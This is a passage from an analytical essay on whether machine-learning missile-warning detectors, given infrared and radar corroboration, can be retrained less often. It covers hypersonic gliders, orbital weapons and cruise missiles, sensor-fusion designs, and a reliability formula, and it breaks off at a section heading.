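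Some of the best evidence is secret. For example, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Ability to Defend Against a Hypersonic Missile Attack* (2026) has no public version, even in redacted form. The public estimates come mostly from short intelligence summaries and from physicists who used published data.

### Sensing failures and classification failures

A sensing failure occurs when a sensor receives no usable signal from a missile, for example because the missile is below a radar's horizon. Retraining the software cannot fix this, because it has no usable signal to classify. Fixing it requires a better sensor or an additional one in a better place.

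A classification failure occurs when the sensor receives a usable signal but the software mislabels it. Retraining can fix this if engineers have suitable examples, but it would not help if an attack and a harmless event produced identical measurements.

Official error categories do not separate missiles too faint for the satellite from missiles that a filter wrongly rejected. In passages on regional warning that Hayes quotes, Strategic Command's instruction calls a missed missile a "mission failure" and some kinds of wrong label "event mistyping". Both kinds of miss would presumably count as mission failures, so a count of those failures would not show whether the Space Force needed new satellites or newer training data.

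| Weapon | Infrared satellites detect | Warning radars detect | Most likely failure | Would retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic glider | A bright launch, then a dimmer glide | Little until it is a few hundred kilometres away | Late confirmation | With the label, not the delay |
| Weapon in partial orbit | A bright launch, then a short burn before re-entry | An object in low orbit | Late confirmation, or confusion with a satellite | Only if it differs from a satellite launch |
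| Ballistic missile on a lower path | A bright launch on a flatter climb | The warhead, later than usual | Wrong type, or late confirmation | With the label, not the delay |
| Cruise missile | Weak heat | Almost nothing | Neither sensor detects it | Hardly |

Most of the differences in radar detection come from how high each weapon flies. On a round Earth of radius *R*, an object at height *h* rises above a radar's horizon when its distance along the ground falls to:

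distance = *R* × arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*))

With *R* = 6,370 km, some typical heights give these distances:

| Object | Height | Distance at which it clears the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead at the top of a normal path | 1,370 km | 3,850 km |
| Ballistic warhead at the top of a lower path | 300 km | 1,900 km |
| Weapon in a very low orbit | 120 km | 1,200 km |
| Glider | 50 km | 800 km |
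| Cruise missile | 0.1 km | 36 km |

Radars usually detect objects at a somewhat shorter range than the horizon allows, because they do not search all the way down to it. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) estimates a detection range of perhaps 1,000 km for an object orbiting at 120 km.

### Hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic glider begins its flight on a large rocket, as a ballistic warhead does. It then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, turning if necessary. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2025), which studies foreign militaries for the Pentagon, puts its gliding height at 15 to 50 km.

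In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) simulated an intercontinental glider based on the HTV-2, an American test vehicle. Existing satellites would readily detect its launch. About ten minutes later it would begin to glide, 3,100 km from the launch site and 49 km up. The Greenland radar could detect an ordinary missile fired from Russia at about that time, but the glider would be too low for any radar more than about 800 km away to detect. A radar near the target might detect it only about three minutes before impact.

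This delay could mislead people as well as software. Officers expecting a ballistic missile would have no radar report at minute ten, and might reasonably take its absence as evidence against the infrared report. An up-to-date detector that recognised the booster could warn them that the missile might carry a glider, so they would not expect the usual radar report, but it could not make that report arrive sooner.

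Infrared satellites may be able to follow the glider after its motor burns out. Friction with the air can heat its surface to well over 1,000°C, while a warhead coasting through space is usually at or below room temperature. Estimates of how strongly the glider would radiate differ greatly. At 6 km/s, Tracy and Wright's model gives about 370 kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power radiated in a given direction. They assumed that SBIRS could detect anything above 6 kilowatts per steradian.

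Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, simulated the airflow in more detail and calculated only 22. They found that Tracy and Wright had assumed a flight angle that gives the glider too little lift to stay level and used a formula that overestimates its heating. By their calculation, the glider would be too faint for the old Defense Support Program satellites but still nearly four times as bright as SBIRS needs to detect it.

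Tracy and Wright (2023) replied that this supported their main conclusion, that current satellites can detect a fast glider. They welcomed the new data but pointed to an earlier simulation by another team, which gave about 100 kilowatts per steradian in conditions where Candler and Leyva's simulation gave 18. A difference in altitude explains some of that gap, but apparently not all.

The dispute matters less now that the older satellites are retired, because both sides expect SBIRS to detect a fast glider. How far the glider's infrared signal would exceed the SBIRS detection threshold is still uncertain, because the assumed threshold comes from a 2004 study of a hypothetical satellite. A glider also becomes fainter as it slows.

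Pentagon officials disputed Tracy and Wright's original conclusions. One suggested to Breaking Defense (2021) that Russia and China, which are investing heavily in hypersonic weapons, understood the weapons' value better than two scientists without access to classified data. That may be true, but their investment is better evidence that gliders are useful than that satellites cannot detect them, since a glider's ability to turn also helps it get past interceptors.

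A satellite could detect a glider, but its software could still reject the track. A filter trained on rocket plumes may have had few training examples of a hot object that crosses the upper atmosphere without a burning motor. Radar software could have a similar problem because, as Tracy and Wright note, the layer of hot, electrically charged gas around a glider might change its radar return. Retraining on recordings or good simulations could reduce both errors.

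According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon wants new satellites to track gliders because gliders fly so differently from existing missiles. These satellites could cover much of the flight that ground radars miss, but confirming a SBIRS detection with them would not be dual phenomenology, since both systems detect heat.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that China has deployed a glider on the DF-17, a regional missile with a range of up to about 2,000 km. A former American commander seemed to confirm that China's intercontinental DF-41 could carry a nuclear-capable glider. Russia announced in 2019 that its intercontinental Avangard glider had entered service, but the Congressional Research Service cites assessments that Russia will probably deploy only a few.

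### Weapons in partial orbit

A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into a low orbit, then fires a small rocket to bring it down before it completes a full orbit. The Soviet Union declared such a system operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. No country has deployed one since, according to Wright and Fetter. In 2021 China tested a vehicle that reportedly circled the Earth and released a hypersonic glider. The Defense Intelligence Agency says no such weapons are in service today but expects China to have 60 by 2035 and Russia fewer than 12.

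Satellites would detect the launch as they would any large rocket's. Wright and Fetter think officers could notify the president as quickly as they would for an ordinary missile if American analysts already knew from tests or other intelligence that the booster carried orbital weapons. An up-to-date detector could therefore save time at the start of the attack.

In Wright and Fetter's timeline, radar detects a low orbital weapon 15 minutes after launch, five minutes later than it would detect an ordinary missile and five minutes before impact. The rocket that brings the warhead down fires about 17 minutes after launch, and nobody can accurately predict the target until that burn ends.

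Wright and Fetter write that current doctrine allows the United States to launch its silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected an attack. Like other writers who describe a binding rule, they cite no document for it. If they are right, the radar confirmation would come too late even if both detectors worked perfectly. By RAND's old estimate, Minuteman missiles need about seven minutes to get safely away, so the president would have to decide by minute 13, two minutes before the radar report.

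Wright and Fetter are more optimistic, and think an attacker could not be confident of preventing retaliation. Even in the Defense Intelligence Agency's forecast for 2035, China and Russia together have too few orbital weapons to destroy 400 missile silos, which supports this view. The more serious danger is an attack on leaders and command posts, which would require far fewer warheads.

The agency also says these weapons can avoid early warning systems by flying over the South Pole, which is only partly true because the United States still operates a south-facing radar in Florida that it built in response to the Soviet system. But two other south-facing radars, in Georgia and Texas, closed in 1995, so an attack from the south would meet fewer radars than one from the north.

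**An orbital weapon disguised as a satellite is the hardest case for confirmation by both infrared and radar.** Infrared satellites would detect a real space rocket, and radars would track a real object in orbit. Both sensors would be working properly, but the weapon would still look like a harmless satellite. Calculating its path without machine learning would not help, because the calculation would correctly show that the object was not going to land. Wright and Fetter estimate that the first clear sign of an attack might come less than ten minutes before impact.

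Retraining might help a little, for instance by teaching software to recognise the engine burn that begins the descent. But satellites often fire their engines to change orbit, and an attacker would design the disguise to leave as few differences as possible. False alarms are another problem, because the United States, China and Russia launched 303 space rockets in 2025. A detector that flagged 1% of them as possible attacks would raise about three alarms a year, probably all false.

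Information from sources other than the two sensors would be more useful. Countries normally publish notices of space launches at least two days ahead, and intelligence agencies might learn of the weapon. Its builders would probably want to test how the warhead survives re-entry, and other countries would notice the test. Wright and Fetter consider a disguised attack extremely risky, and think a government would try one only if it believed an American nuclear strike was already likely.

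### Lower and manoeuvring ballistic paths

A ballistic missile can also fly on a lower, faster path than usual. For a 7,500 km flight from Russia to Washington, Wright and Fetter calculate that a normal path takes about 30 minutes and peaks at 1,370 km. The lower path takes about 21 minutes and peaks at around 300 km, but the missile can then carry only about 80% of its usual payload.

The satellite would detect the same bright plume in either case. But the missile would turn towards the horizontal earlier in its climb, so a detector trained only on normal launches might give it the wrong type or range. This should be among the easier errors to fix, because engineers would already have recordings of the booster's heat and could simulate the new path using well-understood mechanics.

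A warhead on a lower path would clear the horizon at about half the usual distance, so radar would detect it later. Once the warhead was in view, radar could calculate where it would land as usual. The lower path therefore leaves less time for confirmation but does not make the radar check less reliable.

Wright and Fetter know of no public evidence that Russia or China has tested a long-range missile on such a path. The United States tested a submarine-launched Trident II on one in 2005. An attacker might use a lower path without a test, but would be less confident that the warhead could withstand the extra heating.

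A warhead that turns only after re-entering the atmosphere mainly creates uncertainty about which target it will hit, because radar will already have confirmed that it is coming. Tracy and Wright reported in 2021 that deployed long-range ballistic missiles were not designed to manoeuvre during re-entry, although the United States had tested warheads that could.

Missiles that manoeuvre earlier are already in service. The Defense Intelligence Agency says Russia can strike parts of the United States from aircraft, ships or ground launchers with aeroballistic missiles, which combine ballistic flight with aerodynamic turns. An aircraft could launch one from a place where satellites have never recorded a missile. A detector that had learned to rely on familiar launch sites might then reject a clear plume. Retraining could correct that error, but not a sensor's failure to detect a small, faint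 motor.

### Cruise missiles

A cruise missile flies through the atmosphere like an aircraft. Richter and Tom note that its infrared signature is weak compared with a ballistic missile's plume. It can also fly low enough to stay hidden from a ground radar until it is a few dozen kilometres away, and the large warning radars mainly search for objects in space. Infrared and radar can therefore both fail to sense the missile.

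The United States has other radars for detecting aircraft and cruise missiles, but CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* reports that the North Warning System, a chain of unmanned radars across the Arctic, is nearing the end of its useful life. Retraining the machine-learning detectors would help only where a sensor already records a faint signal that its software discards. More sensitive infrared satellites might detect more cruise missiles, but they might also detect more ordinary aircraft.

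Cruise missiles are a gap in warning, but they have little bearing on how often to retrain missile detectors, because even a new detector would miss a missile that its sensor could not register. Most cruise missiles are also slow. At a typical speed of 900 km/h, a 3,000 km flight takes more than three hours, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack on hundreds of silos. However, a few launched from close to the coast could still reach command posts quickly.

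Land-attack cruise missiles are already in service in large numbers. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that China has about 1,000 and Russia has 300 to 600, counting conventional and nuclear versions together. Russia has also tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with intercontinental range.

### Do rivals choose missiles that trouble both sensors?

Governments choose which missile types to build, so new types are not a random sample of all possible designs. Suppose 5% of possible designs would mislead the infrared detector, 5% would mislead the radar detector, and the two properties were independent. One design in 400 would then mislead both. A government that picked a single design at random would be very unlikely to get one of these. But it needs only one, and if it could assess 1,000 designs, it would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one.

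Some American officials and analysts believe rivals do choose weapons that can evade warning sensors. The Mitchell Institute (2022), a research group that specialises in air and space power, wrote that China and Russia had developed several long-range missiles to evade SBIRS and older sensors. The CSIS paper quotes General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, who told Congress in 2021 that competitors had invested in stealthy platforms "specifically designed to evade detection by existing sensors". The institute and VanHerck were both arguing for better warning systems, so they had reason to emphasise the threat.

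The usual reply is that rivals buy these weapons mainly to get past missile defences. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), Gabbard, the head of American intelligence, told senators that China and Russia were developing systems to penetrate or bypass those defences, and that rivals would probably study American defence plans to shape their own missiles. CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* reports that Russia has often justified new nuclear weapons in the same way. President Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that Russia had developed its new weapons because the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

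Missile defence explains some cases better than others. After China's 2021 test, the arms-control researcher Jaganath Sankaran told Payload, a space news site, that no significant change in American defences would justify an orbital weapon. Wright and Fetter consider missile defence the most plausible motive for such weapons today, but they also point out that a missile can carry only a third to a half as much warhead mass into partial orbit as on a normal path, and that decoys might defeat the defences more cheaply.

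A government trying to evade missile defences could weaken dual phenomenology without intending to, because defence and warning use many of the same radars. For example, flying low can keep a weapon beneath American interceptors that work only in space, but it also delays radar confirmation. An official Soviet missile history, cited by Wright and Fetter, gives evading missile defences as the main advantage of orbital weapons, but it also lists their short flight time and unpredictable targets.

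Stronger defences could also change the infrared signal. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) cites Pentagon studies which found that designers could cut a long-range missile's burn to less than a minute to counter interceptors that attack during the burn. Satellites would still detect the plume, but an outdated filter might reject such a short track. Retraining could fix that, but the detector would still have less time to observe the plume.

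Governments also have reasons to choose weapons that are easier to recognise. A missile deters an opponent only if the opponent knows about it, so governments often announce new weapons and test them openly, which gives other countries data for retraining their detectors. A country that wants a missile for retaliation also has less need to deceive the warning system, because the war would already have begun.

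The Defense Intelligence Agency expects familiar ballistic missiles to remain the main threat to the United States, even as other types become much more common:

| Weapon | China, 2025 | China, 2035 | Russia, 2025 | Russia, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 700 | 350 | 400 |
| Of which orbital weapons | 0 | 60 | 0 | Fewer than 12 |
| Gliders and aeroballistic missiles | 600 | 4,000 | 200–300 | 1,000 |
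| Land-attack cruise missiles | 1,000 | 5,000 | 300–600 | 5,000 |

These figures include conventional weapons. The agency's announcement, *DIA releases ‘Golden Dome’ missile threat assessment* (2025), says the assessment is meant to show what a large new missile defence system would defend against. The forecasts are therefore a better guide to which missile types may spread than to how many nuclear weapons of each type will exist.

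Rivals can exploit the sensors' physical limits much more easily than errors in the software. Anyone can calculate a radar's horizon, but a learned detector's decision rule is secret, so a rival would find it hard to test a missile against it. Rivals who deliberately design a missile to avoid detection are therefore more likely to cause sensing failures, which require new sensors to fix. Classification failures are more likely to be accidental side effects of a new booster or flight path, and more frequent retraining could reduce them.

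## Does merging the sensors' data with machine learning undo the second check?

Merging can undo the second check if a fused verdict, which one model computes from the sensors' combined data, replaces the separate infrared and radar verdicts. Officers who receive only the fused verdict can't tell whether both sensors supported it or it was based almost entirely on one. But merging can also detect missiles that are too faint for either sensor to report by itself, which may include some novel types.

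The US National Security Commission on AI recommended using AI in nuclear command and control for "early warning, early launch detection, and multi-sensor fusion" (quoted in Tamburrini, 2023). Fusion can mean several designs, though, and one outdated component can do much more damage in some than in others.

### Three ways to combine infrared and radar

In the simplest design, infrared software processes only infrared data, radar software processes only radar data, and staff check whether the two reports match in time, place and heading. Hruby and Miller (2021) describe NORAD's work in roughly these terms in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. If an outdated infrared detector misses a new missile, staff still receive the radar report unchanged. They may wrongly dismiss it, but they can see that radar detected something infrared did not.

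Software can also combine the separate verdicts by a fixed rule, such as requiring both sensors to report an attack. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) shows that the best rule for independent sensors is a weighted sum of their verdicts, with larger weights for more reliable sensors. These weights normally come from past performance, so until someone updates them, an outdated detector's weight still reflects how well it detected older missiles.

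In the earlier example, a healthy infrared detector missed 2% of attacks, so its report of "no attack" divided the odds of an attack by about 50. Once the detector misses 30% of attacks, the same report should divide the odds by only about 3. A rule that still used the old weight would discount a correct radar report far too heavily. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that simple rules need little information in advance, while most of the advanced ones depend on statistics that someone has to supply. This favours requiring both reports, a simple rule with no weights that could go out of date.

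In the third design, engineers feed the infrared plume measurements and the radar returns into one network and train it to give a single score for the whole event. The network can learn combinations, such as a certain brightness followed by a certain speed, that neither detector could learn alone. But it doesn't produce a separate radar result that officers could use if the infrared data made the score wrong.

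| Design | If the infrared part goes out of date | What officers can still check |
|---|---|---|
| People compare two verdicts | The infrared verdict may be wrong, but the radar verdict stays intact | Both verdicts |
| A rule combines two verdicts | The combined answer may be wrong, but the radar verdict stays intact | Both verdicts, if the system displays them |
| One model processes all the data | The only verdict may be wrong | The sensor data, if the system displays them |

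In missile warning, the two sensors also report at different times. Three minutes after a launch from Russia, a merged model would have only infrared data, but its output might look the same as it would after radar detection. Hruby and Miller suggest that AI could combine information from space and make predictions before any ground radar detects the missile. This would give leaders more time, but the predictions would include no radar evidence. If the model then carried its early conclusion forward, even a weak radar return might push the score over the threshold for confirmation.

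### Adding weak signals together

*Upstream Data Fusion* (Newman and Mitzel, 2013) presents the best case for merging, based on work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Each sensor's own software usually discards anything below a high threshold to keep false alarms down, so two sensors can both miss a faint target that falls just short. Newman and Mitzel's approach takes the data before those decisions, lets many doubtful candidates through, and uses the other sensors to remove the false ones.

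They illustrate the benefit with two identical sensors whose errors are independent. Each sensor gives an event a score *x*. Harmless events score 0 on average and targets about 3.2, and in both cases the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. There are two ways to combine the scores:

both must agree: *x*₁ > *t* and *x*₂ > *t*

scores added: *x*₁ + *x*₂ > *T*

If the thresholds *t* and *T* are low enough to detect 80% of targets, requiring both sensors to agree cuts false alarms more than tenfold compared with using one sensor. Adding their scores cuts false alarms nearly a hundredfold, because a strong score on one sensor can make up for a weak one on the other.

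The same model can show what happens when a detector is outdated. The calculations below are illustrative and do not come from Newman and Mitzel. The calculations start with both rules confirming the same 0.08% of ordinary harmless events, then change the average scores.

| Event | Average infrared score | Average radar score | Confirmed if both must agree | Confirmed if scores are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
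| Familiar missile | 3.2 | 3.2 | 80% | 90% |
| New missile, weaker on both sensors | 2.2 | 2.2 | 38% | 49% |
| New missile that infrared scores as harmless | 0 | 3.2 | 2.5% | 18% |
| New harmless event that infrared scores as a missile | 3.2 | 0 | 2.5% | 18% |
| New harmless event with a very high infrared score | 6.3 | 0 | 2.8% | 90% |

Adding the scores confirms more missiles in every case, including the new ones, but it also allows more false confirmations, as the last row shows. When both sensors must agree, the radar keeps false confirmations below 3%, however confident the infrared detector is. When the scores are added, a very confident infrared detector can produce a confirmation without any support from the radar, so the second check is in effect lost. An outdated detector could mistakenly be that confident, as the Thule radar was about the Moon.

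Engineers could limit this risk by capping each sensor's contribution. With a cap of 3.5, the 90% in the last row would fall to about 17%, while the detection rate for familiar missiles would fall by less than one percentage point. The other sensor would then always have to supply a score of about 1 or more. This resembles the looser standard for corroboration that Turner proposed in 1969. But a cap is possible only if the system still computes a separate score for each sensor.

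Newman and Mitzel also warn against letting outside information into a sensor's score, because the fusion step may then count it repeatedly as new evidence. Suppose an intelligence report suggests that a launch from a certain region is likely, and both detectors raise their scores for events there. The sum would count the report twice, and the two sensors would appear to support a conclusion that came partly from the report.

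The approach has worked in practice. Newman and Mitzel report that in a live demonstration in 2006, their software reliably detected targets that used countermeasures, with very few false alarms. However, the targets were on the ground, and the two were describing their own laboratory's project and gave no error rates for the demonstration.

Experiments with drones also favour merging. De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026), in *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, compared a model trained on merged visible and infrared images with two separate detectors, counting a drone as found if either detected it. The merged model found 83% of the drones and the separate detectors found 77%. Requiring both detectors to agree would have found fewer still. Sakellariou, Votis and Lalas (2024), in *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps*, merged thermal,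 optical and radar data and reached an F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections, of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.91 for the best single sensor.

The gain can be larger for faint objects. *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (Westerkam, Möderl and colleagues, 2026) simulates a method that processes the raw signals of several radars jointly. It outperformed a conventional method that first extracts detections and then tracks them, particularly when signals were weak. All the sensors were radars, so this supports using weaker signals but doesn't test combining sensors that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared.

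Merging the sensors' data could work well for a hypersonic glider. A merged system might link the glider's faint heat track to the first few radar returns before either detector alone would have reported it.

McCullough, Byrd and colleagues studied a problem closer to that of outdated detectors. In a missile-defence simulation, they combined infrared and laser-radar data to classify the objects in a missile attack. They concluded that the techniques could make classification more robust to unexpected conditions and to a classifier whose performance had degraded. This supports merging, although a simulation can only test conditions that its designers thought to include.

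### When a merged model goes out of date

The drone experiments did not test what happens as the world moves away from the training data. One of the few field tests of this involved cattle. Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, trained software to tell whether cows were lying down or standing. It used movement data from a neck collar, readings from a sensor in the animal's stomach, and weather measurements. They trained it on data from 2024 and tested it on 43 new cows in 2025. A score of 1 would be perfect:

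| Data used | New cows, same year | New cows, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Collar only | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Collar and weather | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Collar and stomach sensor | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| All three | 0.89 | 0.49 |

Merging the data from all the sensors gave the best result in the first year, but a year later the collar alone did slightly better, scoring 0.54 against 0.49. That gap is small compared with the variation from cow to cow, so it is better evidence that the extra sensors stopped helping than that they did harm overall. The harm from the stomach sensor is clearer, because adding it to the collar cut the score for recognising cows that were lying down from 0.52 to 0.14.

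Uka and colleagues found that the merged model still relied most heavily on the stomach sensor in the second year, when its readings no longer meant what they had in training. A merged missile-warning model could likewise give more weight to infrared data whose meaning had changed than to a radar return that was still informative. The comparison with cattle is clearly limited, because the second year covered only three days, the collar data changed too, and Uka and colleagues did not test separate detectors combined by a rule, which might also have failed.

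Research on driving gives a reason to expect the problem in other merged models. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues write in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) that tightly merged models are brittle when one sensor degrades, because the bad data corrupt the internal features that all the sensors share. Engineers often have to retrain the whole network. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) points out that with separate detectors, people can ignore a failed sensor's output and more easily see which sensor caused an error.

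A merged model can do worse than a single sensor if training favours one input too strongly, according to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025). *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that deliberate changes to one input could mislead standard merged models, even though most of the inputs were unaltered. Those were worst-case changes, which would be hard to design against a secret detector.

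Merged models need not be this brittle. *The More, the Merrier* (2025) presents one that stayed more stable than a comparison model when researchers added noise to its images. About 5% of its test cases could be solved only by combining sound and images. Training methods therefore matter, but noise in an image resembles a failing sensor more than it resembles a new type of missile, which may produce a clear signal that the model misreads.

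Venkatachalam and colleagues tried a compromise for self-driving cars, keeping separate camera and lidar detectors and training a small additional network to adjust how much weight each one gets in fog. This improved results by 14% over a rule that did not adapt, without retraining either detector. A similar network might help a warning system handle solar glare or interference. It would help less with a new missile, because the network also has to learn from examples when to give a detector less weight.

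### Merged data in Chinese early warning

Richter and Tom think China's interest in merging sensor data may weaken dual phenomenology there. They drew on Chinese military textbooks, newspaper commentary and technical papers, many by researchers at military institutions, and on the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's forces. China has built both large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it has the equipment to check one against the other, but Richter and Tom judge that it probably lacks dual phenomenology as a safeguard.

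Some of the papers Richter and Tom cite propose using AI to combine a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output. Authors linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang wanted to make recognition faster and more automatic. Richter and Tom argue that officers must know which sensor a report came from before they can check it against another, and that a combined output can make the source harder to trace. With only minutes to decide, officers may prefer one high-confidence assessment to two separate ones.

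Their other evidence concerns speed. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missed attacks, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. They also mention an official at a missile research academy who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A preference for speed would make some sense for China, which has long kept a small nuclear force and so has more to lose from a missed attack.

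Richter and Tom are open about how uncertain this is. They write that merging data does not prove China lacks dual phenomenology, and that secrecy makes a high-confidence judgement difficult. They also name three signs that would point the other way:

- Fused results only advise officers and do not form the basis for nuclear use.
- China uses "dual algorithms", or separate assessments for each type of sensor.
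- Chinese leaders talk more about the risk of false alarms.

Richter and Tom found few of these signs in Chinese publications. But technical papers are a better guide to what engineers are studying than to what officers must do before reporting an attack. American engineers also publish research on merging sensors, and that research would be a poor basis for guessing NORAD's procedures. Richter and Tom's point about tracing a verdict back to its sensors is more persuasive than their conclusion about China, and it applies to any country that adopts fused verdicts.

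### A Pentagon project to merge threat data

The United States is also looking for software of this kind. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals due on 24 September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI tools that merge radar and other sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports. The unit says existing tools struggle to keep threat models current, so it wants the software to update its models of weapons' performance in real time.

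New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert and record where its data came from. The alerts may go to human analysts or directly into automated workflows.

The call does not describe the project as part of nuclear attack confirmation. Peck reported it as a missile-defence project, and Agahi later discussed it in the context of nuclear warning. A connection could still develop. Hruby and Miller mention reports that NORAD was already working with the Defense Innovation Unit in 2021 on Pathfinder, a system that merges military, commercial and government sensor data to help with early warning.

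If similar software were used for attack warning, continuous updates would directly address the problem of outdated detectors, because a new missile could be added to the threat models soon after its first test. But a mistaken update would spread just as quickly, and it could affect how the software interprets radar and infrared data at the same time. Merging intelligence reports with sensor data also risks the double counting that Newman and Mitzel describe, unless the software tracks which conclusions rest on the same report.

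### What records and separate displays preserve

A record of where data came from would let officers see that a verdict at minute three was made without radar data. It could also help them trace false data, such as the test data of November 1979, to their source. With good records, engineers could rerun a merged model without the infrared data to see whether its verdict changed. That check would be reliable only if they had trained the model to work with one sensor missing.

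But a record that radar data entered the model doesn't show that the data supported its conclusion. Software can estimate how much each input contributed, and Uka and colleagues used such a tool on their cattle model. The stomach sensor ranked first in both years, although the model's performance had fallen by almost half. An officer looking at a similar ranking would have seen nothing unusual. The confidence score isn't an independent check either, because it comes from the same model.

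Separate displays preserve more of the second check if the software behind them is also separate. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised false attacks partly because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. A radar display that shows only the tracks selected by a merged model would not give officers that protection. Even with truly separate displays, officers who see a fused verdict of "attack" first may read an ambiguous radar track as support for it. Hruby and Miller call such excessive trust in a machine's results automation bias. Showing the separate verdicts first might reduce it. Neither displays nor records would correct an error that both detectors had learned from shared training data.

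A warning system could keep separate detectors for confirmation and run a merged model beside them. The merged model would alert officers to faint events and prompt a closer search of each sensor's data, but its detections would not count as one of the two confirmations, because it uses the same data as the detectors. This would keep much of the benefit of merging without letting a high-confidence detection from one sensor confirm an attack alone. A missile that only the merged model could detect would still go unconfirmed, but officers would know there was something to look for.

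## Does a second sensor justify retraining less often?

A second sensor can justify retraining less often if the goal is to keep at least one detector up to date and new missiles rarely make both outdated. It does not justify this if the goal is to avoid failing to confirm a real attack, because confirmation requires both detectors, and two detectors are more likely than one to include an outdated one.

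### The case for waiting

The reconstructed argument is that a pair of detectors should tolerate longer gaps between updates than a single detector could. Each new version needs recertification, which takes money, staff and test time on sensors that also have to watch for real attacks, and it may contain a fault that the old one didn't have. Keeping the old version is less risky than it might seem, because it still recognises the older missiles that make up most of a rival's arsenal. And since infrared satellites and radars measure different things, one detector may well recognise a missile that is new to the other.

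Falcone (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, argued for nearly the opposite. Falcone thought strategic developments were frequent enough that such systems might need changes to their algorithms, and therefore recommended that developers work in short cycles, with users testing each version for errors. However, Falcone was writing about machine learning across nuclear command and did not estimate how often a missile detector would need retraining.

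### What a new version has to go through

Recertification is a burden, although its size is not public. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction requires "strict control" of the warning system's design and procedures. Hayes describes an office that enforces this control to stop uncoordinated changes from undermining the warning mission, partly through committees called Configuration Control Boards that review proposed changes. A Strategic Command branch, J65, also certifies the infrared satellites' data for both strategic and theatre warning, so a retrained infrared filter might have to satisfy two groups of users with different tolerances for false reports.

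Strategic Command has certified the second SBIRS sensor in a highly elliptical orbit, along with its ground systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, according to the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, this meant the equipment had shown it could provide "timely, accurate, and unambiguous warning data". A learned detector would be harder to certify on those terms, because testers can show that a new version still recognises old missiles, but they have only simulations for a missile that no sensor has recorded.

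The 21st Space Wing's *Maintenance Scheduling* (2017) covers some of the routine work in its rules for units that operated warning sensors. Tests of new software normally required a worksheet listing the procedures, objectives, staff and equipment. For the more formal categories of test, outside testers had to coordinate the worksheet with the units at least six weeks ahead. Each unit had five working days to comment, and a squadron commander or senior officer had to approve its participation. Schedulers had to avoid anything that would degrade missile warning unacceptably, and real events could put a test on hold.

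The six weeks' notice was for one test, so it is not an estimate of how long a full recertification takes. The nearly three years between the infrared filter's proposal and its expected acceptance give a very rough upper guide, but that period included development. Responsibilities have also changed since 2011. By December 2022, according to Space Operations Command, the warning squadrons were reporting to US Space Command's warning centres as well as to NORAD, so a different headquarters may now certify changes. But the nuclear forces still normally control software strictly. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) sets mandatory rules for missile software under the Air Force's nuclear certification programme.

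### A formula for two ageing detectors

Safety engineers have a similar problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a pair of emergency shut-off valves. Nobody knows that a valve has stuck until someone tests it, and testing too often is expensive. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), guidance from an industry group on functional safety, gives a formula for two such units when engineers test both at the same time:

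share of time both have failed ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

For missile detectors, λ is the average number of times a year that a detector becomes stale, and τ is the retraining interval in years. The shared-failure fraction, β, is the fraction of staleness that affects both detectors at once. The result is usually called a probability of failure, but Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it can equally be read as the average share of time the system doesn't work.

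The chance that a single detector is stale is zero just after an update. It then rises by roughly λ each year, reaching λτ just before the next update returns it to zero. The average chance is half that peak, so the detector is stale for a fraction λτ/2 of the time.

If two detectors become stale independently, the chance that both are stale *t* years after an update is (λ*t*)². The 61508 Association averages this over the interval:

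(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λ*t*)² d*t* = (λτ)² / 3

Multiplying the two detectors' averages would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low because both detectors are freshest at the same time and oldest at the same time. In the full formula, the factor (1 − β) limits this term to the independent part of each detector's staleness.

The last term, βλτ/2, covers a missile that makes both detectors stale at once. Here the pair behaves like a single detector that becomes stale βλ times a year. Such an event is equally likely at any point in the retraining interval, so the detectors stay stale for half the interval on average. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, makes the same point about equipment that fails because of a sudden shock.

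### Retraining every three years

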